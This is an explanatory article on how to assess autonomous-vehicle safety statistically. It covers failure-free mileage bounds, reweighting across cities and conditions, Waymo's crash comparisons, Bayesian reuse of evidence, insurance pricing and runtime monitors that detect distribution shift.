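Suppose a failure, such as a fatal crash, occurs at a constant rate of λ per mile, and what happens in one mile does not affect any other. The chance of driving n miles without a failure is then about e^(−λn). To claim with confidence c that the true rate is below λ, the company needs so many failure-free miles that a car with rate λ would have had at most a 1 − c chance of completing them. Setting e^(−λn) equal to 1 − c gives

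n = −ln(1 − c)/λ.

Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than one per 100 million miles takes about 300 million miles without a failure, or about 474 million if one failure occurs. That rate is slightly better than human driving, since the American death rate has been about 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026).

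The constant failure rate is a strong assumption because it requires the same car in the same conditions throughout. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) partly defend it in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. They argue that a simple safety subsystem, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, could keep the overall failure rate roughly steady while the learned software changes. They do not extend this argument to a thoroughly retrained model or a move to another country.

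If the failure rate varies, the chance of a clean record depends on the average rate over the miles driven, so the formula bounds that average. Suppose a company drives 300 million miles without a failure, but its current software drove only the last 50 million. Those 50 million miles alone support an upper bound of six failures per 100 million miles, which is six times the bound from the full record.

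### When the mix of miles changes

As with the dry and wet crossings earlier, the rate can also change while the software stays the same. Suppose a fleet drives 98% of its miles in ordinary conditions, with 0.5 incidents per million miles, and 2% in heavy rain at night, with 5 per million. Its overall rate is

0.98 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 5 = 0.59 per million miles.

In a city where heavy rain at night makes up 20% of the miles, the same cars have a rate of

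0.80 × 0.5 + 0.20 × 5 = 1.4 per million miles.

After 100 million miles and 59 incidents in the first city, a standard 95% interval for the rate runs from 0.45 to 0.76 incidents per million miles. The interval is correct for the first city's mix, but the second city's rate is almost twice the interval's upper end.

If the company knows how often each condition occurs in both cities, it can reweight its old results. Let r(x) be the expected number of incidents in a mile driven in conditions x, and let p_old(x) and p_new(x) be the probability densities of those conditions in the two cities. Multiplying and dividing by p_old(x) gives

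R_new = ∫ r(x) p_new(x) dx = ∫ r(x) [p_new(x)/p_old(x)] p_old(x) dx.

The right-hand side is an average over the old miles, with each mile weighted by w(x) = p_new(x)/p_old(x). Statisticians call this importance weighting. In the example, an ordinary mile has a weight of 0.8/0.98, or 0.82, and a mile in heavy rain at night has a weight of 0.2/0.02, or 10. The first city's 49 incidents on ordinary miles and 10 in heavy rain at night then count as 40 + 100 = 140 incidents in 100 million miles, which gives the correct rate of 1.4 per million miles.

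The estimate is right on average, but although it draws on 100 million miles, it is only about as precise as an estimate from 14 million miles driven in the second city. The cars drove so little in the conditions that now matter that most of the estimate comes from ten incidents, each counted ten times.

Importance weighting also assumes that r(x) stays the same, so it cannot correct for new software. And it fails where p_old(x) is zero, as with the icy crossings, because there are no old miles to reweight.

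Snow is one example. Waymo says the cities in its crash comparison have no appreciable snowfall, so neither its own data nor the human data include snow. In July 2026, Waymo announced it was preparing to drive without a human at the wheel in Denver, where it snows every winter. Miles from Phoenix or Los Angeles cannot show how the cars will handle snow, however those miles are weighted.

### Waymo's crash comparison

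Waymo is the only operator of driverless cars that publishes its mileage in enough detail for others to calculate crash rates. Its latest comparison with human drivers, released in September 2026, covers 271.3 million rider-only miles through June 2026. The table gives crashes in which anyone was injured, per million miles and regardless of fault.

| Area | Rider-only miles (millions) | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
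|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| All five | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

Waymo also had 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle, and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death (about 3, where human drivers would have had about 58).

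The benchmark comes from state records of police-reported crashes and estimates of how far people drive in the counties where Waymo operates. It includes only passenger vehicles and excludes freeways. It counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because a collision between two human drivers belongs in both drivers' records. In 2022, the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles.

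People do not report every crash to the police, but Waymo must report to NHTSA any crash with an alleged injury. Waymo therefore raises the injury-crash rate for human drivers, assuming that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without this correction, the overall benchmark would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower. Waymo does not apply this correction to the airbag and serious-injury benchmarks.

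Waymo also adjusts the benchmark for place, because its cars spend more time than the average driver in some parts of a city. It divides each city into small areas and calculates

B = Σ_g s_g h_g,

where s_g is the share of Waymo's miles in area g and h_g is the human crash rate there. This is importance weighting applied to the human drivers, so that their record matches Waymo's mix of places. It doesn't adjust for time of day, since the human mileage data are annual averages, or separately for weather.

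### How much depends on the benchmark

The 82% figure combines results from different cities. Waymo drove 30% of its miles in San Francisco, but the city accounted for about 54% of the injury crashes expected of human drivers, so it has a large influence on the total. If Waymo had driven half its miles in Phoenix and half in Los Angeles, and each city's crash rates had stayed the same, the overall reduction would have been 68%.

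An independent study reached a different result for San Francisco. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with human driving in the same urban areas. The researchers read the reports of crashes involving automated cars and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each one, instead of correcting the human data for unreported crashes. They counted 64 crashes by driverless Waymo cars that met this test. The resulting crash rate was 68% below the human rate, with a 95% interval from 60% to 75%.

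Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, though this is based on very few crashes. The smaller reduction in San Francisco is probably partly due to the police data. Waymo (2025) says in the release notes to its comparison that California's police records systematically omit crashes that only damage property, which makes human drivers there look safer. In Teoh and colleagues' figures, Waymo's injury crash rate in San Francisco was 76% lower than that of human drivers.

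The two human injury benchmarks also differ far more in San Francisco than in Phoenix or Los Angeles. In those two cities, Waymo's benchmark is about 1.45 times that of Teoh and colleagues, almost exactly the effect of the correction for unreported crashes. In San Francisco, it is 5.3 times as high (6.71 against 1.27). Most of the remaining difference is probably geographic, since Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, while Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most.

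Waymo's choice is reasonable if its cars do spend their time on the more dangerous streets, but it affects the headline figure. If San Francisco's benchmark were 1.27 plus the correction for unreported crashes, the overall reduction would be about 71% instead of 82%. Waymo's cars would still have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) makes the general point that comparing crashes per mile is valid only if the benchmark, geography and operating conditions match.

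Driverless cars often travel empty, leaving fewer people to injure. Teoh and colleagues found no occupants in 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) compared crashes of similar severity across all operators and found that someone was hurt in 28% of those involving driverless cars and 66% of those involving human drivers. When Jang counted only driverless cars with passengers, the first figure rose to 44%, so occupancy accounted for about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that its figures include injuries to people outside the car, and that its crashes in which an airbag deployed, a measure that doesn't depend on whether anyone is in the car, fell by about as much as its injury crashes. Still, if the cars carried passengers on more of their miles, the injury rate could rise with no change in how they drive.

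Other differences can make Waymo look better or worse. Waymo says overnight miles make up about four times as large a share of its driving as of the average person's, Autonomous Vehicle International reported. Driving is more dangerous at those hours, so ignoring time of day probably makes Waymo look worse. In the IIHS study, 48% of Waymo's crashes were on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human crashes. This suggests that Waymo drove more on slow roads, which would work in its favour, but the human figure omits many crashes with no recorded speed limit, and nobody has the mileage by speed limit to check.

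Teoh and colleagues also caution that a crash rate below the human average does not make a fleet "safe", because that average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Waymo answers that it set out to measure its effect on the roads as they are, and that it uses a separate safety case to decide whether a release is safe enough.

Even the definition of a crash can change during data collection. Until June 2025, operators had to report any property damage to NHTSA. Since then, they have had to report damage below $1,000 only for some types of crash, such as when the automated car strikes another vehicle. No human benchmark has the same rule, so Waymo stopped comparing its minor crashes with those of human drivers. A company that ignored the change would have seen its rate of minor crashes fall even if its cars drove as before.

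### Freeways, new cities and new software

Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, so it does not measure crash reduction on freeways. Waymo says it has too few freeway miles for a separate comparison. Even with enough miles, a crash rate would not reflect the entries into closed lanes that led to Waymo's freeway recalls.

The mileage total includes five metropolitan areas, although Waymo also carries passengers in others, including Dallas, Houston and Nashville. Waymo adds a city only after logging enough miles there. In June 2025, for example, it left Atlanta out of the comparison for lack of miles. Waiting is statistically sensible, but it leaves a city out of the published comparison when the cars have the least experience there.

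Atlanta has since become Waymo's example of safety in a new place. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) quotes the company as saying that a typical driver would have had about 1.2 serious crashes over the first 5.4 million miles, while Waymo had none. However, a fleet with the human crash rate would have a 30% chance of having none over that distance. The record for all injury crashes is much stronger. By June 2026, Waymo had had about 7, while human drivers would have had about 56. That is good evidence about Atlanta and somewhat encouraging for similar cities. Teoh and colleagues note that their results may not apply to the places Waymo enters next.

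The comparison also combines every software release since driverless service began. Waymo argues that splitting the miles would leave too few for each release, that recent miles dominate the total, and that studies of automatic emergency braking also pool different manufacturers' systems. Recent miles do make up a large share of the total. An earlier version of the comparison had 220.6 million miles through March 2026, so the cars drove 19% of the total in the following three months.

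At that pace, Waymo could test some claims about a single release. The human benchmark for serious-injury crashes is 0.21 per million miles, so by the failure-free formula, a release would need about 14 million miles without one to show with 95% confidence that its rate is lower. If the whole fleet ran that release, this would take less than four weeks. Showing a rate below one death per 100 million miles would take about a year and a half, by which time Waymo would probably have replaced the software. Waymo makes no separate claim about deaths because it does not yet have enough miles.

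### Using beliefs along with miles

The failure-free formula uses only the miles driven. An assessor usually knows more, for instance from simulation or checks on the safety subsystem. Bayesian inference can include this knowledge as a prior distribution, which describes how likely the assessor considers each failure rate before road testing. But when there are few or no failures, the result depends heavily on the prior, and nobody can justify its exact shape.

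Conservative Bayesian inference avoids having to choose one. The assessor states a few beliefs that they can defend, considers every prior consistent with them, and reports the lowest confidence that any of these priors gives. Suppose the assessor's belief is that the failure rate is at most ε with probability θ. After n failure-free miles, the lowest confidence that the rate is at most p is

C = θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n].

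This comes from a prior with only two possible rates. A good car has rate ε, the highest that still counts as good, and a bad car has a rate just above p. Such a bad car is the hardest to rule out because it fails only slightly more often than the claim allows.

Zhao and colleagues applied this to a claim that a car has no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the American rate in 2013. The failure-free formula requires 275 million miles. If the assessor is 90% sure beforehand that the car is a hundred times safer than that rate, 69 million miles are enough. If the assessor is only 10% sure, 476 million are needed. A strong prior belief can replace a lot of driving, so it is important to ask what the 90% is based on.

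Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, extend the method to a car that moves from winter to summer driving in one city with the same software. Let X_A and X_B be its probabilities of failure per scenario in winter and summer. They assume that

P(X_A ≤ ε) = θ, P(X_B ≤ ε) = θ and P(X_B ≤ X_A) = φ.

The last condition expresses the belief that summer is "no worse than" winter, which lets winter evidence support a summer claim. In the example, the claim is that the car fails in at most 1 in 1,000 summer scenarios, with ε set at 1 in 10,000, θ at 80% and φ at 90%. The value of φ is based on a fall in difficult scenarios from 14% of the total in winter to 9% in summer.

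One paper reports that 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones. Adding the 1,000 winter scenarios to 200 failure-free summer ones raises the confidence from 84.4% to 89.9%.

Those percentages are higher than the stated assumptions allow. The table shows a prior that meets all three conditions. The last column is each case's probability multiplied by the chance that such a car would complete 1,000 winter and 200 summer scenarios without failing.

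| Possible car | Prior probability | Winter failure probability | Summer failure probability | Weight after testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good in both seasons | 70% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.621 |
| Good only in summer | 10% | Always fails | 1 in 10,000 | 0 |
| Good only in winter | 10% | Never fails | Just over 1 in 1,000 | 0.082 |
| Bad in both seasons | 10% | Just over 1 in 1,000 | Just over 1 in 1,000 | 0.030 |

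The confidence in the summer claim is 0.621/(0.621 + 0.082 + 0.030), or 84.7%. A true worst case cannot be higher than this, so 89.9% is too optimistic for the conditions as printed. Without the winter scenarios, the same prior gives 82.7%, not 84.4%. By this calculation, the 1,000 winter scenarios add as much confidence as about 160 summer ones, so the reported ratio of roughly eight to one is still plausible.

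More winter evidence helps only up to a point. With this prior, the confidence peaks at about 86% after 2,200 winter scenarios and falls to 76% after 10,000. As the failure-free winter record grows very long, it becomes more likely that the car never fails in winter, and one of the possible cars that never fail in winter is bad in summer. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern in earlier work and called it "too good to be true".

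They also calculated how many more miles a car would need after moving to another city. Suppose a car has driven 69 million miles without a death in City A, enough to support the claim there. If the assessor is certain that City B is no more dangerous for the car, the car needs no further miles. If the assessor is 99% sure, the car needs about 19 million miles in City B, and if the assessor is 80% sure, it needs about 170 million. The last figure is larger than 69 million because the assessor had a strong direct belief about the car's safety in City A but only an indirect one about City B.

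### When the new conditions are harder

The method depends on the "no worse than" belief, and a move from summer to winter gives no reason to hold it. If the assessor in the seasonal example is only 50% sure that the new conditions are no worse, the worst-case confidence after 1,000 old and 200 new scenarios is about 76%. The 200 new scenarios alone give 83%, so the old evidence no longer helps. In Zhao and colleagues' version, if φ is no greater than 1 − θ, the worst-case confidence is zero however long the car drives.

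The belief can also be wrong when the new conditions look easier. Suppose the car fails ten times as often in difficult scenarios as in ordinary ones. If the share of difficult scenarios falls from 14% to 9% in summer, the car should then be safer. But if summer also brings more cyclists and children onto the streets, and the car's failure rate in ordinary scenarios rises by more than about half, the car will fail more often overall.

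If the failure rate within each group does stay the same, a company can still make a weaker claim about harder conditions. Let k be the largest importance weight, meaning the greatest factor by which any situation becomes more common. Then

R_new ≤ k × R_old.

If the share of difficult scenarios rises from 9% in summer to 14% in winter, k is 1.56, and a bound of 1 in 1,000 becomes about 1 in 640. In the earlier example of rain at night, k is 10, so 0.59 incidents per million miles becomes a bound of 5.9. That bound is far above the true rate of 1.4, but calculating it requires no estimate of the failure rate in each condition. If it snows in winter and the summer data include no snow, k is infinite and there is no bound.

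### What a failure log needs to record

All these calculations assume that the company knows what went wrong in its old data. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a safety monitor that checks each planned movement and either allows it or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening unnecessarily or by missing a danger. In the paper's hypothetical log of 50,000 decisions, each kind of failure occurs twice, and all the decisions come from one software version in one narrow set of conditions, such as daytime city driving on dry roads. A less detailed log would give only the total of four failures.

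A total of four failures in 50,000 decisions doesn't show how many were missed dangers and how many were unnecessary interventions, and the difference matters when conditions change. Suppose 100 of those decisions involved a real danger, and the company moves to a city with ten times as many dangers. If all four failures were missed dangers, the company should expect about 40 in the next 50,000 decisions. If all four were unnecessary interventions, it should expect about four more of these and no missed dangers.

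Salako and Muhammad found that such coarse data can produce dangerously optimistic claims even when an assessor tries to use them cautiously. Caution can backfire partly because no single prior is the worst case for every question. Zhao and colleagues had warned that taking the worst-case prior for one measure, such as the average failure rate, and using it for another leads to optimistic errors.

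Recording the type of failure is sometimes hard. If the monitor brakes and no crash follows, the company doesn't know whether there would have been one without braking. It has to simulate what would have happened, including how other road users would have reacted, and the label is only as reliable as that simulation. Salako and Muhammad leave errors in these labels out of their model.

### Pricing insurance in a new city

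An insurer faces the same problem when a robotaxi company enters a city, because it has to set a price before there are any local claims. Actuaries have long combined a small group's own record with the average of a larger one. The standard formula is

estimate = Z × own rate + (1 − Z) × overall rate, with Z = w/(w + K),

where w is the number of miles driven in the city. K is larger when each city's record is noisy and smaller when cities truly differ from one another. Z, the credibility weight, approaches 1 as local miles accumulate.

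Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, applied this to 648 Waymo crashes over an estimated 116 million miles in four cities. Z, the weight given to a city's own record, was 0.46 in Phoenix and 0.12 in Austin, which implies that a city needs about 56 million miles before Z reaches one half. The weighting reduced Austin's rate from 10.2 crashes per million miles to an estimated 6.1, much closer to the overall rate of 5.6. These rates include many minor crashes, so they are not rates of insurance claims.

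The Phoenix rate of 2.9 is probably too low. Jang did not have each city's mileage for the period and divided the total according to the cities' shares of all miles through 2025. Phoenix had 40% of those miles, but Waymo's published totals imply that it had only about a quarter of the miles in early 2026. Overestimating Phoenix's mileage lowers its calculated crash rate and tends to raise the other cities' rates.

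For cities with no record, Jang used a model that compares cities by their streets, population and past crashes by human drivers, then gives more weight to data from similar cities. Boston most resembled San Francisco. The 95% intervals for future crashes per million miles were 0.2 to 3.9 in Denver, 0.14 to 8.3 in Boston and 0.05 to 11.3 in Miami. The upper end of Miami's range is more than 200 times the lower end, so an insurer would struggle to set a price from it.

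The middle estimates, between 0.7 and 1.2, are also suspiciously low, since all four existing cities had rates of at least 2.9. In the model, the most common software version has about six times the baseline crash rate, and the forecasts appear to omit this effect. Including it would bring them close to the existing cities' rates. The effect may be weak evidence about the software, because Waymo does not publish miles by version.

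Jang tested the models by leaving out one city at a time and predicting its crashes from the other three. Letting the crash rate differ between cities made the predictions far more accurate than using one rate for all. Giving more weight to similar cities did not improve them further. His simulations suggest that reliably detecting such a benefit, if it exists, would take about twelve cities.

Local driving results change the forecasts quickly. Miami's middle estimate would fall from 0.68 to 0.30 if the first million miles there had no crashes, and would rise to 2.1 if they had three.

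## Detecting a shift in operation

Crashes and insurance claims reveal a change in conditions only after something has gone wrong. To detect a change sooner, a company can use a runtime monitor, which is software that checks data the robotaxis constantly produce during operation, such as camera images, a neural network's internal values and the confidence of its output. These data don't include the correct outputs, because nobody labels a drive as it happens.

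*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) sorts monitors by what they check. A design-domain monitor checks whether current conditions are within the operational design domain. An out-of-distribution monitor compares inputs with the training data. An out-of-model-scope monitor uses a model's internal values or output to estimate whether the model is making an error.

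### Checking the design domain

A design-domain monitor can be a short list of rules. The robotaxi in the earlier examples is allowed to drive only when rainfall is below 2.5 mm an hour, so the monitor compares the rain sensor's reading with that limit and raises an alarm if the reading is, for example, 6 mm an hour. Engineers can verify such rules one by one, unlike the parameters of a neural network.

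Measuring the conditions is often harder than writing the rule. Yoo and colleagues' test of weather labelling showed this for fog at night. Dario and colleagues had a similar difficulty with software that finds the runway in camera images as an aircraft lands. Their monitor could check the aircraft's position and angle but not the weather, because the dataset had no weather records.

The rules also accept every condition inside the design domain, including drizzle at dusk, which the summer tests hardly covered. To detect such gaps, a monitor has to compare live data with the data used in the tests.

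### Comparing live and stored distributions

*SafeML* (Aslansefat, Sorokos and colleagues, 2020) proposes a way to detect a shift in a classifier's inputs. Before release, engineers train the classifier on trusted, labelled data and store the distribution of each feature in each class. In operation, the car collects a buffer of inputs and groups them by predicted class, since it has no true labels. It then measures the distance between the live and stored distributions. If the distance is small, the car uses the classifier's output. If it is large, the car prompts a person to take over or uses another method.

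One of the distances in SafeML is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance,

D = max_x |F_stored(x) − F_live(x)|,

where F(x) is the share of inputs whose feature value is at most x. Suppose the feature is the brightness, from 0 to 100, of images that the car classifies as pedestrians.

| Brightness at most | Stored images | Live images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 30% | 25 points |
| 40 | 20% | 65% | 45 points |
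| 60 | 55% | 85% | 30 points |
| 80 | 90% | 100% | 10 points |

If the gap is no larger at any brightness in between, D is 0.45. With a large stored set and 15 independent live images, D would exceed about 0.34 by chance in 5% of cases even if nothing had changed. With 120 live images, that threshold falls to about 0.12.

Researchers have used both small and large buffers. In *Towards Improving Confidence in Autonomous Vehicle Software*, Aslansefat, Kabir and colleagues used 15 images of German traffic signs and added a resampling test to discard distances that could be due to chance. In *Keep your Distance*, Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (2022) calculated that they needed 91 samples in the CARLA simulator and raised this to 120 frames, or four seconds of driving, as a margin. A car at 50 km/h travels about 56 m in that time, and consecutive frames are far from independent. If the car spends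 those four seconds under a railway bridge, all 120 images are dark, and the monitor raises an alarm over a brief change in lighting.

The alarm threshold is also hard to choose. The SafeML documentation gives no universally safe threshold or buffer size, so the designers of each application must choose both. Farhad and colleagues tested their threshold on an easy distinction between batches in which the classifier got every frame wrong and batches in which it got 80% right. Even so, the balance between true and false alarms was much worse for simulated drivers who ignored traffic signs and speed limits than for moderate drivers.

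A distance is useful for safety only if it rises when the classifier gets worse. Bergler, Tavakoli Kolagari and Lundqvist, in *Case study on the use of the SafeML approach*, tested this on 23 classes of objects cropped from the nuImages driving dataset and report that distance and accuracy were correlated. Road barriers, which vary a lot in appearance, had the lowest accuracy (76%) and an unusually large distance. But the test images came from the same dataset as the training images, so there was no drift. The result suggests that varied classes are harder to recognise, but it does not show that the distance would rise as a city changed.

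Aslansefat and colleagues' original experiments also give reason for caution, because they show that statistical distances can overestimate accuracy. On one artificial dataset, a simple classifier was 51% accurate in its worst trial, while the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance implied an accuracy of 77% and another distance implied 99%.

Comparing one feature at a time can also miss a change in how features combine. Suppose 20% of driving takes place in rain and 30% at night, and the two are independent, so 6% takes place on rainy nights. If all the driving in rain later takes place at night, that share rises to 20%, even though rain still accounts for 20% of driving and night for 30%.

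A classifier two-sample test can detect such combinations. Engineers train a classifier to tell old recordings from new ones and test it on equal numbers of each. If its accuracy is a, the total variation distance between the two distributions is at least 2a − 1. De Candido's network told German from American traffic recordings with 97% accuracy, so the distance between those two distributions is at least 0.94 if the test represented both datasets equally.

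*Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to road-test logs, after a neural network has reduced each scenario to a short list of numbers. The researchers also average the classifier's output over groups of similar scenarios to find which kinds have become more or less common. On artificial data with a small, local difference, the classifier was 53.1% accurate, enough to detect the shift. They hold the driving software fixed because a car's behaviour affects the scenarios it encounters. If a company compares recordings from before and after a software update, the test may detect the update rather than a change in the city.

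### Using the features of vision foundation models

Brightness is a poor indicator of what an image contains. A vision foundation model is a large neural network, trained on a broad collection of images, that turns an image into a list of numbers called features. Images with similar content tend to have similar features, so a monitor can measure how unusual a new image is by how far its features are from those of the training images.

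Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, tested four families of these models (CLIP, DINO, DINOv2 and Grounding DINO). They combined the features with five scoring methods:

- average similarity to all the training images
- similarity to the average training image
- a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the training data
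- a Gaussian mixture, which models the data as a sum of bell-shaped clusters
- a normalising flow, which learns a reversible transformation from the features to a standard bell curve and uses it to calculate how dense the training data are at any point

The normalizing flow worked best with Grounding DINO. The monitor passes a camera image through the foundation model, uses the flow to calculate the density at the resulting features, and raises an alarm if the density is below a threshold. It needs no labels for the live images and no access to the car's own perception model.

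The table compares four monitors on images with unfamiliar objects or a changed appearance. Each figure is the share of these images that a monitor wrongly accepted as familiar when its threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar images. Most tests used Cityscapes training images as the reference and Cityscapes validation images as the familiar cases.

| Test images | Change | Grounding DINO with flow | Same network type trained on ImageNet, with flow | GradNorm | Output entropy |
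|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost and Found | Real hazards on the road | 16% | 44% | 43% | 88% |
| Bravo-Synobj | Artificially inserted objects | 2% | 53% | 94% | 86% |
| Foggy Cityscapes | Artificial dense fog | 0% | 35% | 6% | 90% |
| Bravo-Synrain | Artificial rain | 2% | 5% | 0% | 86% |

ImageNet is a standard collection of labelled photographs. GradNorm uses the perception model's gradients, and output entropy measures how evenly that model spreads its probability across the possible answers.

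Fog and rain change most of an image, while an unfamiliar object may occupy only a small part of it. GradNorm detected almost all the artificial fog and rain but missed 94% of the images with inserted objects. Keser and colleagues suggest that ImageNet training is enough for a model to recognise changes in weather, and that the foundation models' broader training helps them recognise new objects. But the monitors score whole images, so it is unclear whether they responded to the object or to something else, such as an unfamiliar street or traces of the image editing.

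Real changes and mild artificial ones were harder to detect. Grounding DINO with the flow missed 35% of images of real rain in ACDC, a dataset of driving in bad conditions, and 2% to 8% of those with fog, darkness or snow. The artificial rain included drops on the lens, whereas the real images showed only rain in the surroundings. The monitor also missed 36% of images with light artificial fog. Keser and colleagues tried many combinations of model and scoring method on these datasets, so the one that did best would probably do somewhat worse on new data.

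### When the model is unsure

A perception or planning model usually gives a score to each possible answer, and a monitor can raise an alarm when no answer clearly wins. If a planner gives probabilities p₁ to p_k to k candidate paths, its normalised entropy is

H = −(1/ln k) Σ_i p_i ln p_i.

H is 0 when one path has all the probability and 1 when all paths are equally likely. For four paths with probabilities of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1%, H is 0.12.

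The monitor in *AutoAgent0* (2026) computes an uncertainty score from the entropy of a planner's 32 best candidates and the gap between the top two candidates' scores. An alarm prompts a vision-language model to choose between continuing normally and stopping in a safe place. *AutoAgent0* describes the uncertainty score as a heuristic, not a calibrated probability, so 0.8 does not mean an 80% chance of failure.

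A planner can be uncertain when nothing is wrong. If a van blocks the lane, waiting behind it and passing it may both be safe, and the planner may split its probability evenly between them. A planner can also be confident and wrong. If it learned to recognise a closed lane by its cones, it may give nearly all its probability to driving into a closed lane that has none. In the benchmark by Keser and colleagues, output entropy missed 86% to 90% of the changed images, and the uncertainty scores that Malinin and colleagues tested did little better at detecting new cities.

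Another approach is to train a monitor on the model's past errors. Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) did this for LaneSegNet, which draws lane maps from camera images, in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*. They counted a frame as a failure if the matched lanes were more than 0.5 m off on average. They scored each monitor by the probability that it ranks a random failed frame as riskier than a random good one, so guessing scores 0.5. A monitor that measured the unusualness of the model's internal features scored at most 0.73. Training on past failures raised this to 0.78, and a monitor that used only the finished lane map scored 0.83.

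The pattern was similar for VAD, an end-to-end driving model. A monitor trained on VAD's internal planning features scored 0.87, while one that used the car's motion, the driving command and the planned path scored 0.92. A failure here meant a planned path that differed from the human driver's by more than 2 m on average, which is not always a driving error. Adding internal features gave no clear improvement, even for other failures such as touching the road boundary.

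These monitors estimate performance more directly than novelty measures do. However, they were trained on past failures and tested on data from the same datasets as their training data. If the driving model fails in a new way in winter, the monitor may not detect it.

### Explaining which conditions cause errors

An alarm is more useful if engineers can tell what caused it. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, built a monitor that gives the reasons for its alarms as readable rules. They ran the object detector YOLOv5 on 6,127 images from the driving dataset BDD100K and recorded where it missed objects, along with eight conditions for each image, including weather, road type, time of day, brightness and contrast.

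Their algorithm groups images with similar conditions and represents each group by a typical example. An image can belong to a group partially, which is what makes the method "fuzzy". Its degree of membership is

μ = 1/(1 + d²/σ²),

where d is the distance from the typical example and σ measures how spread out the group is. Membership is 1 at the typical example and falls to one half at a distance of σ. Each group has a rule of the form "if conditions resemble this example, the detector is unreliable".

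The algorithm found ten groups and marked two as unreliable. One contained dark, low-contrast images of city streets on clear nights, and the other contained images of city streets on overcast days with a particular combination of brightness, contrast and clarity. Salvi and colleagues used the groups to write a design domain that excludes both sets of conditions.

The rules were much less useful as an alarm. In the first test, on images inside the new design domain, the monitor caught only about 4% of those in which the detector missed something. In the second, it caught none of the roughly one dozen errors that could have led to a collision with a stopped car. False alarms were rare, at about 1% of images in the first test and 3% in the second. A monitor that rejected images at random caught about half the errors in the first test but needlessly rejected 24% of images.

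Salvi and colleagues argue that the gain was small because the design domain already excluded the unreliable conditions. But the detector still missed something in about 41% of the images, so there were still many errors to catch. The comparison between monitors is also uncertain, because caught and missed errors should add up to the same total for every monitor, but the reported totals range from about 40% to 47% of images.

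### Describing a shift in words

The fuzzy rules can only use conditions that someone chose to record. Truetsch, Hauser and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Autonomous Driving Datasets by Describing Differences between Image Subsets*, use a vision-language model to describe differences between two sets of images that nobody listed beforehand. Their method crops individual objects out of the images so that details such as a pedestrian's clothing aren't lost in a busy street scene. The model receives 20 crops from each set and generates ten candidate differences, and this step runs three times with new samples. A second model then compares every candidate with all the crops and ranks the candidates by how well they separate the two sets.

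Truetsch and colleagues tested this on pairs of image sets with a known difference. The top suggestion averaged 73% on images from the web and 56% on driving images they had sorted using human annotations, with half marks for partial matches. A language model assigned the scores, which matched a person's in about 80% of cases.

They also compared pedestrians in the Queenstown district of Singapore with those in Boston's Seaport. Five of the top eight descriptions, such as people wearing work vests, concerned construction work. Annotations and public statistics supported all eight. A company expanding from Boston to Singapore could use this result to check how well its cars detect construction workers.

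The method has trouble with rare differences. Accuracy stayed steady when at least half the images in each set were relevant but dropped quickly below that, and no version worked reliably when very few were relevant. In nuImages, only 42 of 784,444 labelled vehicles are ambulances. A simpler version, which asked the model to suggest and rank differences in a single step, still reported the original difference in 35% of cases after the researchers had removed it by shuffling the two sets together. The method is therefore better suited to explaining a shift that a statistical test has detected than to deciding whether one has occurred.

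### Why an input alarm is not a performance alarm

Most of these monitors detect a change in P(x), the distribution of inputs, but a safety claim depends on how often the car responds wrongly. Festive lights hung over a city's streets may trigger an alarm on every camera even if the cars drive as well as before. Conversely, no monitor that uses only camera images can detect the unsigned ban on right turns on red from the earlier example.

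Dario and colleagues measured how well monitors separate harmless inputs from harmful ones. Their runway detector made an error in 20% of 2,212 test images. The table, calculated from their results, gives the share of images that each monitor rejected when the detector was wrong and when it was right. A monitor that rejected images at random would have the same figure in both columns.

| Monitor | Rejected when the detector was wrong | Rejected when it was right |
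|---|---|---|
| Design domain (position and angle) | 23% | 20% |
| Image statistics, such as brightness | 20% | 19% |
| Detector's internal values | 20% | 8% |
| All three | 48% | 39% |

Only the monitor that used the detector's internal values did clearly better than chance. When the researchers added moderate artificial fog, the image-statistics monitor rejected 76% of the images that the detector got wrong and 79% of those it got right. The monitor detected the fog correctly, but its alarms didn't help identify which images were dangerous. This was a simple monitor in an aviation task, so the percentages don't apply to driving, but driving monitors that look only at inputs have the same limitation.

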